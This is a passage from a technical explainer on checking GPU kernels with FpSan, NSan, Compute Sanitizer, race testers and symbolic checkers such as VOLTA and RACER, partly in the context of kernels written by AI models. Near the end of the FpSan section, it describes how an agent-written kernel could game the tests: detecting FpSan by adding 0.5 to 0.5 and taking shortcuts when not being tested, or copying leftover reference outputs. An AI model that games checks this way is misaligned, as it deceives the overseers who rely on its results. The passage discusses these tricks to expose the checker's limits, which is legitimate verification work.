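The documentation for Triton's Floating-Point Sanitizer (FpSan) recommends comparing an optimised kernel with a simple reference kernel, running both under FpSan. An engineer turns FpSan on with one setting, compiles both kernels, runs them on the same inputs and checks that the outputs match. The reference has to run under FpSan too because FpSan's outputs mean nothing as ordinary numbers. In practice, someone has to write the reference in Triton or Gluon.

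A floating-point number with w bits is one of 2^w bit patterns. FpSan assigns each pattern a unique integer from 0 to 2^w − 1, called its payload, and can always convert the payload back. Arithmetic on payloads is modulo 2^w, meaning that values wrap around to 0 after 2^w − 1. The numbers 0 and 1 have payloads 0 and 1, and −1 has payload 2^w − 1, which behaves like −1 because adding 1 to it gives 0.

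To add two floats, FpSan converts them to payloads, adds the payloads modulo 2^w and converts the sum back into a float pattern. Subtraction and multiplication work the same way. The rest of the kernel can load, store and copy the result as usual. In fp32, about one payload in 256 becomes a NaN pattern. A NaN never equals itself in a floating-point comparison, so the final check has to compare bits.

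Other numbers get scrambled payloads, so 2.0 doesn't become 2. Goucher explained on Hacker News that this is because round numbers have bit patterns that end in many zeros. The fp32 pattern for 42.0 ends in 19 zeros, so it is a multiple of 2¹⁹ when read as an integer. The product of two such integers is a multiple of 2³⁸, which is 0 modulo 2³² and would hide any error in the factors.

To prevent this, FpSan transforms each number in reversible steps. It sets the sign bit aside, multiplies the other 31 bits by an odd constant, combines the result with a shifted copy of itself, and multiplies by another odd constant. It then negates the result if the original number was negative.

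### Arithmetic modulo 256

For 8-bit formats, FpSan works modulo 256, which is small enough to follow by hand. Take three numbers with payloads 200, 100 and 77.

- (200 + 100) + 77: the bracket is 300, which wraps to 44, and 44 + 77 = 121.
- 200 + (100 + 77): the bracket is 177, and 200 + 177 = 377, which wraps to 121.

A kernel that adds in a tree and one that adds in a loop therefore agree exactly.

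FpSan replaces exp(x) with C^x, where C is a fixed number that leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 8. This preserves the law exp(x + y) = exp(x) · exp(y). For example, if C is 5, then 5³ · 5² = 125 × 25 = 3,125, which is 53 modulo 256, and 5⁵ gives the same result.

The exponent is also a payload, so it can wrap around. For example, 200 + 100 is 44 modulo 256, so 5²⁰⁰ · 5¹⁰⁰ must equal 5⁴⁴. It does, because powers of 5 modulo 256 repeat every 64 steps, and 256 is a multiple of 64.

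| Operation | What FpSan computes | Which laws survive |
|---|---|---|
| x + y, x − y, x · y | The same operation on payloads, modulo 2^w | All the usual ones, including a(b + c) = ab + ac |
| exp(x) | C^x | exp(x + y) = exp(x) · exp(y) and exp(0) = 1 |
| max, min | The larger or smaller payload, counting the upper half of the range as negative | The order of comparisons doesn't matter |
| x / y | x times a stand-in for 1/y | x/1 = x and 1/(1/x) = x; cancelling works if y is odd |
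| log, sqrt, erf, floor and others | A reversible scramble, different for each function | Equal inputs give equal outputs |

### The blockwise softmax again

The softmax example from earlier had the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 in two blocks of two. Now let 1, 2, 3 and 4 be the payloads of four scores, and let C be 5 and the modulus 256. The negative powers are 5⁻¹ = 205, 5⁻² = 41 and 5⁻³ = 213. (For instance, 5 × 205 = 1,025, which is 1 modulo 256.)

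The direct method subtracts the maximum, 4, from every score and adds the powers:

5⁻³ + 5⁻² + 5⁻¹ + 5⁰ = 213 + 41 + 205 + 1 = 460, which wraps to 204.

In the blockwise method, each block's sum relative to its own maximum is 5⁻¹ + 5⁰ = 206. The first block's maximum is 2, so the kernel multiplies its sum by 5²⁻⁴ = 41. The result, 8,446, wraps to 254. Adding the second block's sum gives 254 + 206 = 460, which wraps to 204 again. If the kernel omits the factor of 41, the total is 206 + 206 = 412, which wraps to 156, and the comparison fails.

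The correct versions agree for any scores because C^(m₁ − m) · C^(x − m₁) = C^(x − m). FpSan takes m to be the largest payload, which may not belong to the largest score. The versions still agree because the identity holds for any m and both kernels use the same m.

Leaving out the factor changes the denominator of a typical random row by about 0.05 per cent in ordinary arithmetic, but under FpSan it produces an unrelated number. FpSan misses the fault if the first block contains the largest payload, because no correction is needed. With two equal blocks, that happens in half of all random rows, so a test of ten rows would miss the fault about once in a thousand attempts.

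FpSan also exposes errors that later steps would otherwise shrink. The kernel that added 32 numbers instead of 64 passed KernelBench's test because GELU turned both the correct and incorrect totals into almost zero. GELU normally uses the function erf, and FpSan's scramble for erf gives different outputs for different inputs, so the results remain different. A softmax that returns only zeros also fails, however small the correct answers are.

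### What Schanuel's conjecture guarantees

FpSan's theoretical guarantee applies to programs that use only the constants −1, 0 and 1, addition, subtraction, multiplication and exp, and whose floating-point inputs don't affect which operations run. If two such programs compute the same function of the real numbers, FpSan gives identical results for them on identical inputs, provided Schanuel's conjecture is true.

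Schanuel's conjecture, from the 1960s, concerns n numbers that are linearly independent over the rationals, meaning that no sum of them with rational coefficients, not all zero, equals zero. It states that at least n of these numbers and their exponentials are algebraically independent, meaning that they satisfy no nonzero polynomial equation with rational coefficients. In effect, two expressions built from whole numbers using addition, multiplication and exp are equal only when their equality follows from the basic laws of algebra and the law exp(x + y) = exp(x) · exp(y).

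Goucher's proof starts with the set X of all real numbers that can be built from 0, 1 and −1 with the permitted operations. X includes the integers, e, and numbers such as e^e − 3. Macintyre proved in 1991 that, if Schanuel's conjecture holds, the numbers in X satisfy only the equations that follow from the basic laws. Payloads obey all of these laws. One can therefore assign each number in X a payload, turning every exp(x) into C raised to the payload of x, and different expressions for the same number will always receive the same payload.

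Two equivalent programs always return the same result under FpSan when given the same payloads as inputs. Those payloads are ordinary integers, so they belong to X, and the programs give the same real number for them. Under FpSan, both programs return that number converted to a payload.

In practice, very little of this depends on Schanuel's conjecture. If someone has derived the fast kernel from the slow one by regrouping sums, multiplying out brackets and merging exponentials, every step is also valid for payloads, so the two kernels agree even if the conjecture is false. If it is false, FpSan might raise a false alarm over two kernels that are equal only through some undiscovered coincidence, but nobody is likely to write such a pair.

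Goucher extends the guarantee to sine and cosine by using the real and imaginary parts of powers of −3/5 + 4i/5, and relies on the complex version of the conjecture. Modulo 256, cos 1 becomes 153 and sin 1 becomes 52. Their squares sum to 26,113, which is 102 × 256 + 1, so sin² + cos² = 1 still holds modulo 256.

### Agreement does not prove equivalence

Readers on Hacker News soon objected that engineers instead need a guarantee that two kernels are equivalent if their FpSan results agree, and no such guarantee exists.

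The expression 2³¹ · x · (x + 1) equals 0 modulo 2³² for every integer x, because either x or x + 1 is even. A 32-bit kernel could compute the coefficient by starting with 1.0 and adding the running total to itself 31 times, which gives 2³¹ both in ordinary arithmetic and as a payload. If the kernel then added the whole expression to its output, it would pass FpSan on every input but be wrong for almost every real x.

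One reader found an even simpler example, which adds 1.0 to itself and squares the result five times. Ordinary arithmetic gives 2³², or about 4.3 billion, but the payload is 0. Changing the scramble's constants doesn't help, because 1.0 always has the payload 1.

Goucher agreed, and showed with a counting argument that every finite set of payloads has this problem. There are infinitely many polynomials with integer coefficients but only finitely many functions from 32-bit payloads to 32-bit payloads, so some different polynomials must become the same function. Choosing the modulus from a cryptographic hash of the two programs' source code could make FpSan harder to fool, because nobody could write the programs around a known modulus. Goucher wasn't confident that this would stop a determined attacker, who might find a polynomial that is zero for every integer of practical size.

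FpSan is meant to catch accidental errors, and adding 4.3 billion to an attention score is an unlikely one. Long products are a more realistic weakness. Half of all payloads are even, a quarter are multiples of four, and so on, so a random payload has one factor of 2 on average. The product of 64 random payloads is therefore nearly always 0 modulo 2³², and a kernel that mixes up the payloads returns the same 0 as the reference. Products of exponentials avoid this because powers of C are always odd.

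### Division, and correct kernels that fail

An attention kernel ends by dividing a weighted sum of the values by the softmax denominator. The proof doesn't cover division, so Goucher claims the guarantee only for most of self-attention.

Dividing by an odd payload works as usual. Modulo 256, the inverse of 5 is 205, so 7/5 is 7 × 205, or 155, and multiplying 155 by 5 gives 7 again. An even payload has no inverse, because its multiples are all even and so never equal 1. FpSan instead uses another even payload as a stand-in for the inverse. It picks the stand-in so that 1/(1/x) equals x, but x/x still can't equal 1.

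Softmax denominators are often even. Every power of C leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so the sum of N exponentials leaves the same remainder as N. A softmax over an even number of scores therefore always has an even denominator, like the 204 above.

FpSan's stand-in for division often does no harm. If both kernels divide the same payload by the same payload, they get the same result, whatever the stand-in is. The results also match if one kernel divides each term before adding and the other divides the sum. But FpSan can flag a correct rewrite that relies on cancelling a factor. For example, a kernel may split attention among several processing units, let each unit divide by its own denominator, and multiply by that denominator again when it merges the pieces. If a piece has the numerator 7 and the denominator 206, FpSan computes 7/206 × 206 as an even number, which can't be 7,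 so it flags the kernel.

Subtracting the maximum in softmax also relies on cancelling. With three scores whose payloads are 1, 2 and 3, the denominator is 155 without the subtraction and 247 with it. Both are odd, and the last score's share is 199 either way. A softmax that skips the subtraction therefore passes the check on rows of odd length, even though it can overflow in production. Adding a fourth score with payload 4 makes the denominators 12 and 204, both even, and Triton doesn't guarantee that the shares agree. A mismatch would then flag a faulty kernel, but not because of the overflow.

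Constants cause false alarms too. If 0.5 has the payload u, then 0.5 + 0.5 has the payload 2u, which is even and so can't be 1. Replacing 2.0 · x with x + x, or a division by 8.0 with a multiplication by 0.125, gives the same bits on ordinary hardware but generally different payloads. Replacing 1/sqrt(x) with rsqrt(x) usually changes the payload too, because FpSan scrambles the two functions differently.

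Another false alarm comes from minus infinity, which kernels often use to fill the spare places in a row because its exponential is 0. Under FpSan, minus infinity has a payload like any other number, and its exponential is a power of C, which is always odd and so never 0. A correct kernel that pads three scores to four with minus infinity therefore disagrees with a reference that adds up only the three. The faulty kernel described earlier, which pads the row with 0, also disagrees with the reference, so the mismatch alone doesn't show which kernel is wrong. Replacing the padded exponentials with 0 directly avoids the problem.

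Engineers can remove most of these alarms by giving the reference the same constants, functions and padding as the optimised kernel. They have to check each change, though, because if they keep adjusting the reference until it matches, they may copy a mistake from the kernel into it.

### What FpSan leaves unchecked

Triton advises engineers to use ordinary numerical tests alongside FpSan, which doesn't check the following:

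- Rounding. FpSan treats a fused multiply-add and a separate multiplication and addition as the same operation. In version 3.7, Triton's developers split up a fused multiply-add in one of their own kernels "for numeric stability", a change that FpSan can't detect. It can't test batch invariance either, because payload sums come out the same in any order.
- Overflow. A payload that grows too large wraps round, so it never becomes infinite.
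- NaN and infinity. Under FpSan, x = x is true for every payload, including those that stand for NaN, so a kernel's own check for NaN never fires. Yet a lost NaN or infinity was the commonest fault that Shah and Shrestha found with their tolerance-free checks.
- The accuracy of functions such as log and sqrt. The scramble shows whether both kernels apply the same function to the same input, but not whether the chip computes that function well.
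- The decoding of low-precision formats. In a common 4-bit format, the code 0101 stands for the number 3. FpSan simply uses 5 as the payload.
- Races, in which two parts of a kernel use the same memory in the wrong order. Missing synchronisation may change the payloads, but only if the parts happen to collide during the test, so Triton has a separate concurrency sanitizer.

Some proof-based methods also ignore rounding. *RESOLVE* (2026) proves that two kernels share an algebraic specification without accounting for numerical error, and Volta, the checker in *AI as a Compiler* (2026), treats floating-point operations as exact.

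*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) describes a model that replaced CUDA's exponential function with a faster approximate one. The proof tool treated the two functions as unrelated and couldn't prove them equivalent, so the model restored the original. FpSan handles external functions in a similar way, giving each a scramble based on its name. It would flag such a swap even if the approximation was accurate enough, so someone would still have to measure the error.

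The program FpSan tests also differs from the one that runs in production, because FpSan replaces the floating-point instructions before the compiler finishes. The test therefore won't reveal a compiler bug that affects only those instructions.

### Precision lost in casts

A cast converts a number from one format to another. Casting from fp32 to bf16 removes 16 of the 23 fraction bits. FpSan has to shrink the payload from 32 bits to 16, and how it does this determines whether a test can detect that a kernel has switched to the smaller format too early.

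In May 2026, the tool cast a payload to a narrower type by keeping the low bits and dropping the rest, according to an earlier version of Triton's *Floating-Point Sanitizer (FpSan)*. Under this rule, casting before an addition gives the same result as casting after it. For example, if a cast takes payloads modulo 256 to payloads modulo 16, casting 200 and 100 separately gives 8 and 4, which add up to 12. Adding them first gives 44 modulo 256, which also casts to 12. A kernel that accumulated a sum in bf16 therefore matched one that accumulated it in fp32 and cast the total to bf16, so the test couldn't reveal the coarser accumulator.

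By October, Triton had changed the default so that FpSan folds the high bits into the low ones before dropping them. For example, 200 is 12 × 16 + 8 and 100 is 6 × 16 + 4, so casting them separately mixes in 12 and 6, while casting their total, 44 = 2 × 16 + 12, mixes in 2. The two methods usually give different payloads, so a bf16 accumulator now fails against an fp32 one on most random inputs.

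The new default also flags some legitimate kernels, such as one that splits a long sum, casts each partial sum to a smaller format to save memory traffic and then adds the partial sums. For these kernels, Triton offers the setting TRITON_FPSAN_HOMOMORPHIC_CASTS=1, which restores the old rule. (A homomorphic map is one that preserves operations such as addition.) With this setting on, the sanitizer can again miss a coarse accumulator.

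Under either rule, FpSan can't measure how much accuracy a cast loses. When a kernel adds a thousand ones, the payload of the total is 1,000, which fits in 16 bits, so there is nothing to fold in. The bf16 and fp32 accumulators then agree under FpSan, although the real bf16 total is 256. On random inputs, the two accumulators disagree under FpSan, even if the real rounding error would be harmless.

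FpSan loses nothing when it casts between formats of the same width. On real hardware, casting a bf16 value of 100,000 to fp16 produces infinity because the value is too large, but FpSan passes the payload through unchanged. FpSan would probably have missed Z.ai's fault in merging state matrices, because that fault came from TF32, which rounds numbers inside a multiplication but stores them in 32 bits.

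### NSan looks for the errors FpSan ignores

*NSan* (Courbet, 2021) describes an older tool that does nearly the reverse. It keeps the program's own arithmetic and repeats every calculation at higher precision alongside it. Each fp32 number has a 64-bit shadow, and each 64-bit number has a 128-bit one. NSan compares a value with its shadow whenever a function passes the value to another function, returns it or stores it in memory. By default, it warns if they differ by more than about one part in 100,000. It also warns if a comparison such as x < y gives different answers for the originals and the shadows, since the program could then take the wrong branch.

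Courbet tested NSan on a plain loop and on Kahan's method, both adding the same ten million random fp32 numbers. Kahan's method calculates what each addition lost to rounding and corrects for it in the next one. NSan gave a single warning for the plain loop, with a relative error of 0.000036, and none for Kahan's method.

FpSan can't distinguish Kahan summation from plain summation. Kahan's method adds y to the running total to get t, then computes the lost part as (t − total) − y. This is always 0 in exact arithmetic, and also in FpSan's integer payloads. An agent that removed the correction to save time would pass FpSan, but NSan would warn about the result.

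By contrast, NSan gives no warning about the softmax without its correction factor, because NSan's shadow calculation leaves out the same factor and arrives at the same wrong denominator as the program. It can find numerical instability only in the formula it is given, because it has no reference to compare the formula with.

NSan misses some unstable calculations because a shadow value at twice the precision can itself be inaccurate. It can also warn about an inaccurate value that the code later corrects. An instrumented program uses four times as much memory. A simple fp32 sum took 2.3 times as long with NSan, but one benchmark program went from 3.7 seconds to 505 seconds, largely because the 128-bit shadow calculations run in software.

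LLVM, the compiler framework on which Triton is built, adopted the tool following a proposal, *Add numerical sanitizer* (2024), and the code is now in LLVM's *NumericalStabilitySanitizer.cpp*. The tool would need changes before it could complement FpSan, because the version Courbet describes runs on CPUs and doesn't shadow 16-bit or 8-bit floats, the formats in which serving kernels lose most of their precision. Engineers can compare these kernels' output with a 64-bit reference, as Sarkar did, but that shows only the final error, not where it arose.

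### What OpenAI's statement can mean

OpenAI writes that it invested in verification tools such as FpSan "to help validate the correctness of the kernels written by GPT‑5.6 Sol". This probably means that engineers, or Sol itself, ran some of the new kernels and a reference under FpSan and required the results to match. For a kernel that fuses, tiles or reorders its work, a match on many random inputs and awkward shapes is strong evidence that it computes the intended formula, and much better evidence than agreement within a tolerance of 0.01 on five random inputs.

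FpSan can't have proved the kernels correct, because a match covers only the tested inputs and shapes and shows only that the kernel agrees with its reference. If the reference was the previous production kernel, a matching rewrite will have kept any wrong formula in it. OpenAI doesn't say what reference it used, how many kernels it checked, whether a mismatch blocks a release, or how it treated casts. In July 2026, FpSan may still have followed its old rule for casts, under which a sum accumulated in bf16 could match one accumulated in fp32.

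Even if every new kernel produced an FpSan match, the kernels could still overflow or round too coarsely. The word "help" in OpenAI's post is consistent with also running numerical tests for these problems, but the post doesn't describe any.

FpSan is also less reliable against an agent's kernels than against human mistakes, because an agent's search can produce a test exploit even when nobody intends one. Goucher said that FpSan "isn't designed for an adversarial regime". A kernel that copies the right answer from memory left over from the reference run passes FpSan, as it would other tests. A kernel could also detect FpSan by adding 0.5 to 0.5 while it runs. It could then do the full calculation if the sum isn't 1, which means it is being tested, and take a shortcut otherwise. No published account reports a kernel that does this, but it would take only a few lines of code, and an FpSan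 match alone wouldn't reveal it.

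## Sanitizers for memory and race errors, and proofs of equivalence

FpSan compares the numbers that two kernels return on chosen inputs. A kernel can pass this comparison and still write to memory that belongs to other data, or return the right numbers only because its threads happened to run in a convenient order. Memory and race sanitizers check for these faults while the kernel runs but, like ordinary tests, cover only the inputs tried. Symbolic checkers and proofs can cover every input, though so far only for some kernels.

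### Writing past the end of an array

A Triton kernel runs as many copies, called instances, each of which handles one block of the data. In *Triton-San*, Yu, Lu and colleagues describe a kernel that fills a three-element array in blocks of two. The first instance handles positions 0 and 1, and the second handles positions 2 and 3, but position 3 is past the end of the array. The kernel therefore needs a mask, a list of true and false values that controls which positions it writes. For the second instance, the mask should be (true, false). If the programmer sets every entry to true, the second instance also writes to position 3.

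If a kernel writes past the end of a three-element output, an ordinary test still passes it as long as those three elements match the reference. The extra write has no effect if nothing uses the memory that follows, but in a serving program it could overwrite part of another user's KV cache.

*RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) reports the same kind of mistake in Flash Linear Attention, the open-source library that now contains Z.ai's precision fix. One of the library's training kernels works in blocks of 4,096 elements. Given an array of 64, it writes 64 correct values and then 4,032 more past the end of the array.

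Compute Sanitizer, which comes with NVIDIA's CUDA software, contains four tools for faults of access and timing. NVIDIA's *Compute Sanitizer* describes what each one reports:

| Tool | What it reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| memcheck | Accesses outside allocated memory, or at misaligned addresses | The write to position 3 |
| initcheck | Reads of GPU main memory that nothing has written yet | A running total that starts from leftover data |
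| racecheck | Conflicting accesses to on-chip shared memory | Two threads that use the same place without waiting for each other |
| synccheck | Invalid use of synchronisation instructions | A barrier that only some of the threads reach |

These tools work on the compiled kernel, so they don't need its source code. They add instructions around those that access memory or synchronise threads, and then run the kernel. NVIDIA's *Better Bug Detection* demonstrates memcheck on a kernel that should triple 512 numbers but also accesses a 513th. The program ran without visible problems on its own, but with memcheck it stopped with an error that identified the thread, the address and the size of the array.

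NVIDIA then added a second array to the program, and memcheck reported no errors. The bug was still there, but memcheck only tests whether an address is in allocated memory. The second array lay directly after the first, so the address of the 513th number was now allocated. Memcheck would miss the same kind of bug in a serving program that reserves one large region for its KV cache and divides it up itself, because the whole region counts as allocated.

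An option called padding leaves gaps between arrays so that such overruns land in unallocated memory. It is off by default because it can use a lot of memory, and it can't protect on-chip memory. Since CUDA 13.1, the compiler can instead attach the start and end of the array to each pointer. Moving the pointer doesn't change these limits, so memcheck can detect an overrun even if it lands in another valid array. In NVIDIA's example, this method found a bug that the older one had missed. Its overhead is also lower, in some cases by nearly a factor of ten, though NVIDIA doesn't give the total slowdown. Engineers have to recompile the kernel, which then needs more registers and may be too large to launch.

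Even with these improvements, memcheck finds a fault only if the faulty code runs. If every test array has an even number of elements, the kernel that works in blocks of two never writes past the end, so memcheck reports no error.

### When the result depends on which thread runs first

A race occurs when two threads access the same memory, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing determines which goes first. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) uses a small softmax kernel as an example. Each thread stores the exponential of its own score in shared memory, which all the threads in its group can use. It then adds up all the group's exponentials and divides its own by the total. The kernel needs a barrier between the storing and the adding, which is an instruction that makes each thread wait until the others reach it.

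With two threads and the scores 1 and 2, the exponentials are 2.7 and 7.4, and the shares should be 27 and 73 per cent. Suppose the programmer forgets the barrier and shared memory starts as zeros. If the first thread finishes before the second starts, it reads a zero where 7.4 should be and returns 100 per cent. The second thread then returns 73 per cent, which is correct. If the second thread runs first, it returns 100 per cent and the first returns 27 per cent. If both store their exponentials before either starts adding, both results are right.

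A kernel with a race can pass a test every time because its threads happen to stay in step on the test machine. A well-known NVIDIA tutorial on fast summation presents seven kernels, and the last three rely on 32 threads staying in step without a barrier. NVIDIA later stopped guaranteeing this behavior. Driscoll and colleagues' checker reports a race in all three kernels.

Racecheck looks for conflicts of this kind only in shared memory, so it doesn't cover races in the GPU's main memory, which can involve threads in different groups. Vu and Tan ran Compute Sanitizer on 82 bugs they had found with their own tool. It detected 18, but none of the four that were races.

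Triton-San, built by Yu and colleagues, runs Triton kernels on an ordinary processor, where it can use LLVM's established sanitizers to check for memory errors and races. The software that translates the kernels would normally run the instances one after another, so no race could occur. Triton-San therefore gives each instance its own thread. In one example, a programmer forgets to move each instance to its own block, so all 128 instances write to the first two elements of a 256-element array. Yu and colleagues planted bugs in small test kernels, and Triton-San detected all of them with no false alarms. They describe the overhead only as similar to that of existing applications.

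Triton-San runs each instance on a single thread, so it can't reveal a race among the GPU threads inside one instance. In Triton, the compiler decides how those threads share their work. Gluon leaves more of these decisions to the programmer or an agent, so this gap matters more there. Triton's concurrency sanitizer, ConSan, looks for races on the GPU side. Wu, Gu and colleagues presented another tool, for memory errors, at a Triton developer conference (*Triton-Sanitizer*). They describe it as fast and not tied to one type of device.

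### Delaying threads on purpose

*RESOLVE* describes a tester that instead finds races by slowing down some memory accesses and checking whether the output changes. The tester first counts the kernel's memory accesses, then records their addresses and looks for places where two accesses overlap and at least one is a write. Finally, it reruns the kernel with random delays of up to 5,000 clock cycles at those places and compares all of the memory, bit for bit, with runs that had no delays. Because it works on the compiled program, it can test kernels written in CUDA, Triton or Gluon.

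The researchers tried it on 100 kernels that GPT‑5.6 Sol had written for KernelBench level 1, all of which had passed the benchmark's tolerance test. For 41 of them, the recorded addresses showed no possible conflict, so those kernels needed no delays. The median test took 88 seconds.

The tester also revealed that two of the kernels, for simple element-by-element functions, were empty and never accessed memory. This experiment doesn't show how often Sol's production kernels contain such mistakes, because OpenAI's own checks may be much stricter than KernelBench's.

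To measure how many races the tester misses, the researchers had an agent plant synchronisation faults in the same kernels. The tester flagged 92 of the 143 faults. Three of the missed faults were in code that never ran, and 28 never changed the final result. The other 20 involved threads within a single group of 32, which the tester cannot delay separately. Ninety of the 92 detected faults gave different results on repeated runs even without delays. Running a kernel several times and comparing the outputs bit for bit therefore catches many races and requires very few resources.

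The delays were more useful for mega-kernels, which combine much or all of a model in one launch. The researchers found four main-memory faults in three of these kernels, and only one appeared reliably without delays. LUCE, a kernel that runs a small Qwen model, has two clear bugs. One group of threads resets the counter for a barrier while others may already be arriving, and several groups write to the same scratch space.

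The other two faults are in FlashMoE and FastMoE, which serve models that divide their work among sub-networks called experts. Each expert can take a limited number of tokens, and the kernels drop the rest. Which tokens they drop depends on which threads arrive first, so the same batch can produce different results. These kernels are exceptions to Thinking Machines' finding that a model's forward pass hardly ever varies in this way. The researchers were still discussing whether to call the behaviour a bug. Agents repaired all four faults. The FastMoE repair made that kernel 10.5 per cent slower, while the others changed the speed by less than 2 per cent.

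A kernel that returns the same wrong answer on every run passes this test, so engineers still have to show that a passing kernel computes the right function.

### Running a kernel on symbols

A symbolic checker runs a kernel on letters instead of numbers. If a kernel adds x and y and squares the result, the checker obtains (x + y)². To compare it with a kernel that computes x² + 2xy + y², the checker subtracts one expression from the other and simplifies. The difference is 0, so the kernels agree for all values of x and y.

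It can also expose the softmax that omits its correction factor. Take a row of two scores, a and b, in two blocks of one score each, and let M be the larger score. In the correct kernel, the denominator is

e^(a−M) + e^(b−M).

Multiplied by e^M, this becomes e^a + e^b, the same as in a plain softmax. The faulty kernel doesn't correct its first term, so its denominator is

1 + e^(b−M),

which becomes e^M + e^b. The two results are equal only if M = a, that is, if the first score is at least as large as the second. The checker rejects the kernel because the formulas must agree for every a and b.

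The hard part is to decide whether a long expression is always zero. Driscoll and colleagues proved a rule for expressions of the form

p₁·e^(h₁) + p₂·e^(h₂) + …

where every p and h is a polynomial, and no two h's are equal or differ only by a constant. Such an expression is zero for all inputs only if every p is zero. With one variable, the reason is that one of the exponentials outgrows the others as x increases, so nothing can cancel it unless its polynomial is zero. After that term is removed, the same argument applies to the remaining ones. A checker can therefore collect like terms and see whether any are left.

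This rule also handles the expression 2³¹·x·(x + 1), which FpSan misses. Over the real numbers, the expression is a polynomial with nonzero coefficients, so a symbolic checker rejects a kernel that adds it to the output.

### VOLTA

VOLTA, a checker that Driscoll and colleagues built, works on PTX, the lowest-level instruction set that NVIDIA documents. CUDA and Triton kernels both compile to PTX. VOLTA runs each thread symbolically until it reaches a barrier, records every shared-memory access on the way, and reports a race if two threads' accesses conflict. It needs to try only one order of execution, because Driscoll and colleagues proved that if one order has no race or deadlock, every other order gives the same expressions. They checked the central step of this proof with a proof assistant.

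It confirmed equivalence in 26 comparisons, three of which compared a kernel with itself as a sanity check. The others covered sums, matrix multiplications, a convolution and several versions of FlashAttention. The kernels came from people, a compiler and language models. One model-written convolution had gone through 13 rounds of optimisation and ran about 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's version. Every comparison took less than three minutes. Z3, a general-purpose solver, couldn't settle the harder FlashAttention cases even for a single output number.

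VOLTA also detected five known races in two open-source projects and confirmed that the fixes removed them. While checking the convolution, Driscoll and colleagues noticed that current GPUs tolerate some reads past the end of a shared-memory array. In their example, 64 threads read an array of 48 numbers. The extra threads receive zeros, which the kernel never uses, and Compute Sanitizer may report nothing. VOLTA flags these reads, which could cause problems on a future chip.

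These results hold only if the size of the data is fixed and the data doesn't affect which instructions run or which addresses they access. That excludes the kernels that choose experts in a mixture-of-experts model. VOLTA also doesn't support square roots, which many normalisation kernels need. It compares only the first group of threads in each kernel and assumes the other groups behave the same way. If each instance ran as its own group, VOLTA would miss the write past the end of the three-element array, because that write happens in the second instance.

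VOLTA does not model rounding and treats conversions between number formats as exact. It would therefore accept the bf16 sum that stops increasing at 256, and it would have missed Z.ai's fault.

### RACER

RACER, Vu and Tan's checker, also works on PTX and exact real numbers, but it runs all the groups of threads and can follow a computation through several kernel launches. To save time, it proves the result for one output position and reuses the proof wherever the formula is the same apart from the names of the inputs. In one case, 16 proofs covered 8,192 positions.

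RACER treats uninitialised memory as unknown symbols. For example, one library has a kernel that adds partial sums to a total without first setting the total to zero. Memory often contains zeros during a test, so the result looks right. RACER finds that the result is the correct sum plus an unknown c. The same treatment defeats the simplest memory exploit described earlier, because an output that the kernel never writes consists of unknown symbols and can't match the reference.

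Vu and Tan checked 2,408 kernels from 41 open-source collections:

| Outcome | Kernels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent in at least one set-up, with no sign of a bug | 1,698 | 70.5% |
| Possible bug | 197 | 8.2% |
| Ran out of time | 14 | 0.6% |
| RACER refused to run the kernel | 499 | 20.7% |

They identified 82 distinct bugs, 76 of them previously unknown. Maintainers or independent contributors had confirmed 41 of the new ones. Flash Linear Attention had 11, all confirmed. The two bugs in vLLM were already known.

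Six of the bugs produce errors smaller than the usual tolerance. One kernel has to recover a variance from a stored value that includes a small constant ε, but it adds ε instead of subtracting it. If the variance is 1 and ε is 0.00001, the kernel returns 1.00002. Another kernel should replace every number from −0.5 to 0.5 with zero, including the endpoints, but it leaves exactly 0.5 unchanged, a value that a random test will almost never contain.

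Vu and Tan judged that even a tester who could try every input in the right set-up would find only 47 of the 82 bugs by comparing outputs within a tolerance. The older checker VOLTA detected only nine, mostly because it couldn't run the other kernels. This comparison favours RACER because it includes only bugs that RACER's users had found, so it doesn't measure how many bugs the other methods would catch and RACER would miss. Vu and Tan identified six of the 82 themselves, by reading kernels on which RACER had reached no verdict.

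Each proof applies to one set of data shapes and launch settings. A language-model agent directed by Vu and Tan produced some of the references. If a reference and a kernel contain the same mistake, RACER will report them as equivalent.

### Proving a simpler version

RACER rejects kernels that use features it can't model. RESOLVE avoids many of these limits by using proofs about simpler programs. It applies only to kernels that pass the test with delays. If the kernel's output differs from the reference's in any bit, an agent rewrites both programs to do as little work in parallel as possible. Each simplified program's output must match its original's bit for bit on every test input. Agents then translate the simplified programs into Kuiper, a language for proofs about GPU code, and prove that both satisfy the same specification. An agent writes this specification from the reference alone,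 so the new kernel can't influence it.

Kuiper's proofs ignore rounding, so they can treat two kernels as equivalent even if they add numbers in different orders. The proofs cover every input of the chosen shape, but they apply to simplified versions of the kernels. Only tests check that these versions match the kernels that will run. A kernel can therefore fail on an untested input even if its simplified version and the proof are correct.

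Of the 100 kernels that Sol wrote, 15 matched their references bit for bit and needed no proof. The researchers took 14 of the remaining kernels through the full process and proved 11. Two of the other three used operations that Kuiper doesn't yet support. The third replaced an exponential with a polynomial approximation, so it couldn't be proved equal to its reference over the real numbers. The median kernel took 143 minutes and 5.7 million input tokens, nearly all of them for the specification and proof.

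The method also worked on three fast versions of a fused operation found in current language models, written in CUTLASS (NVIDIA's library for matrix multiplication), Triton and Gluon. The researchers don't know of any other rigorous method that can handle these kernels. The Triton and Gluon versions produced bit-for-bit identical results, so the researchers proved equivalence for only one of them. The method's success here is encouraging for OpenAI's case, since Sol's training covered Triton and Gluon.

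### Proofs about floating-point numbers

*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* takes a stricter approach with two proof tools, Lean and VerCors. An agent uses Lean to prove that a kernel gives the same fp32 results as its PyTorch reference, and VerCors to prove that the kernel has no races and stays within its own memory. The equivalence proof treats functions such as exp as unspecified symbols, so it holds for any version of exp as long as both programs use the same one.

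The researchers tried this on 30 KernelBench problems and allowed each model five valid attempts:

| Model | Same results (Lean) | Safe (VerCors) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.6 Terra | 18 | 23 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 23 | 22 |

Each model had only one run, so the difference between them may not be reliable. A kernel can also be safe even if its safety proof fails. In one case, Opus 5 wrote a safe matrix multiplication but didn't state the size of the arrays, and VerCors accepted the same code once Opus 5 stated it.

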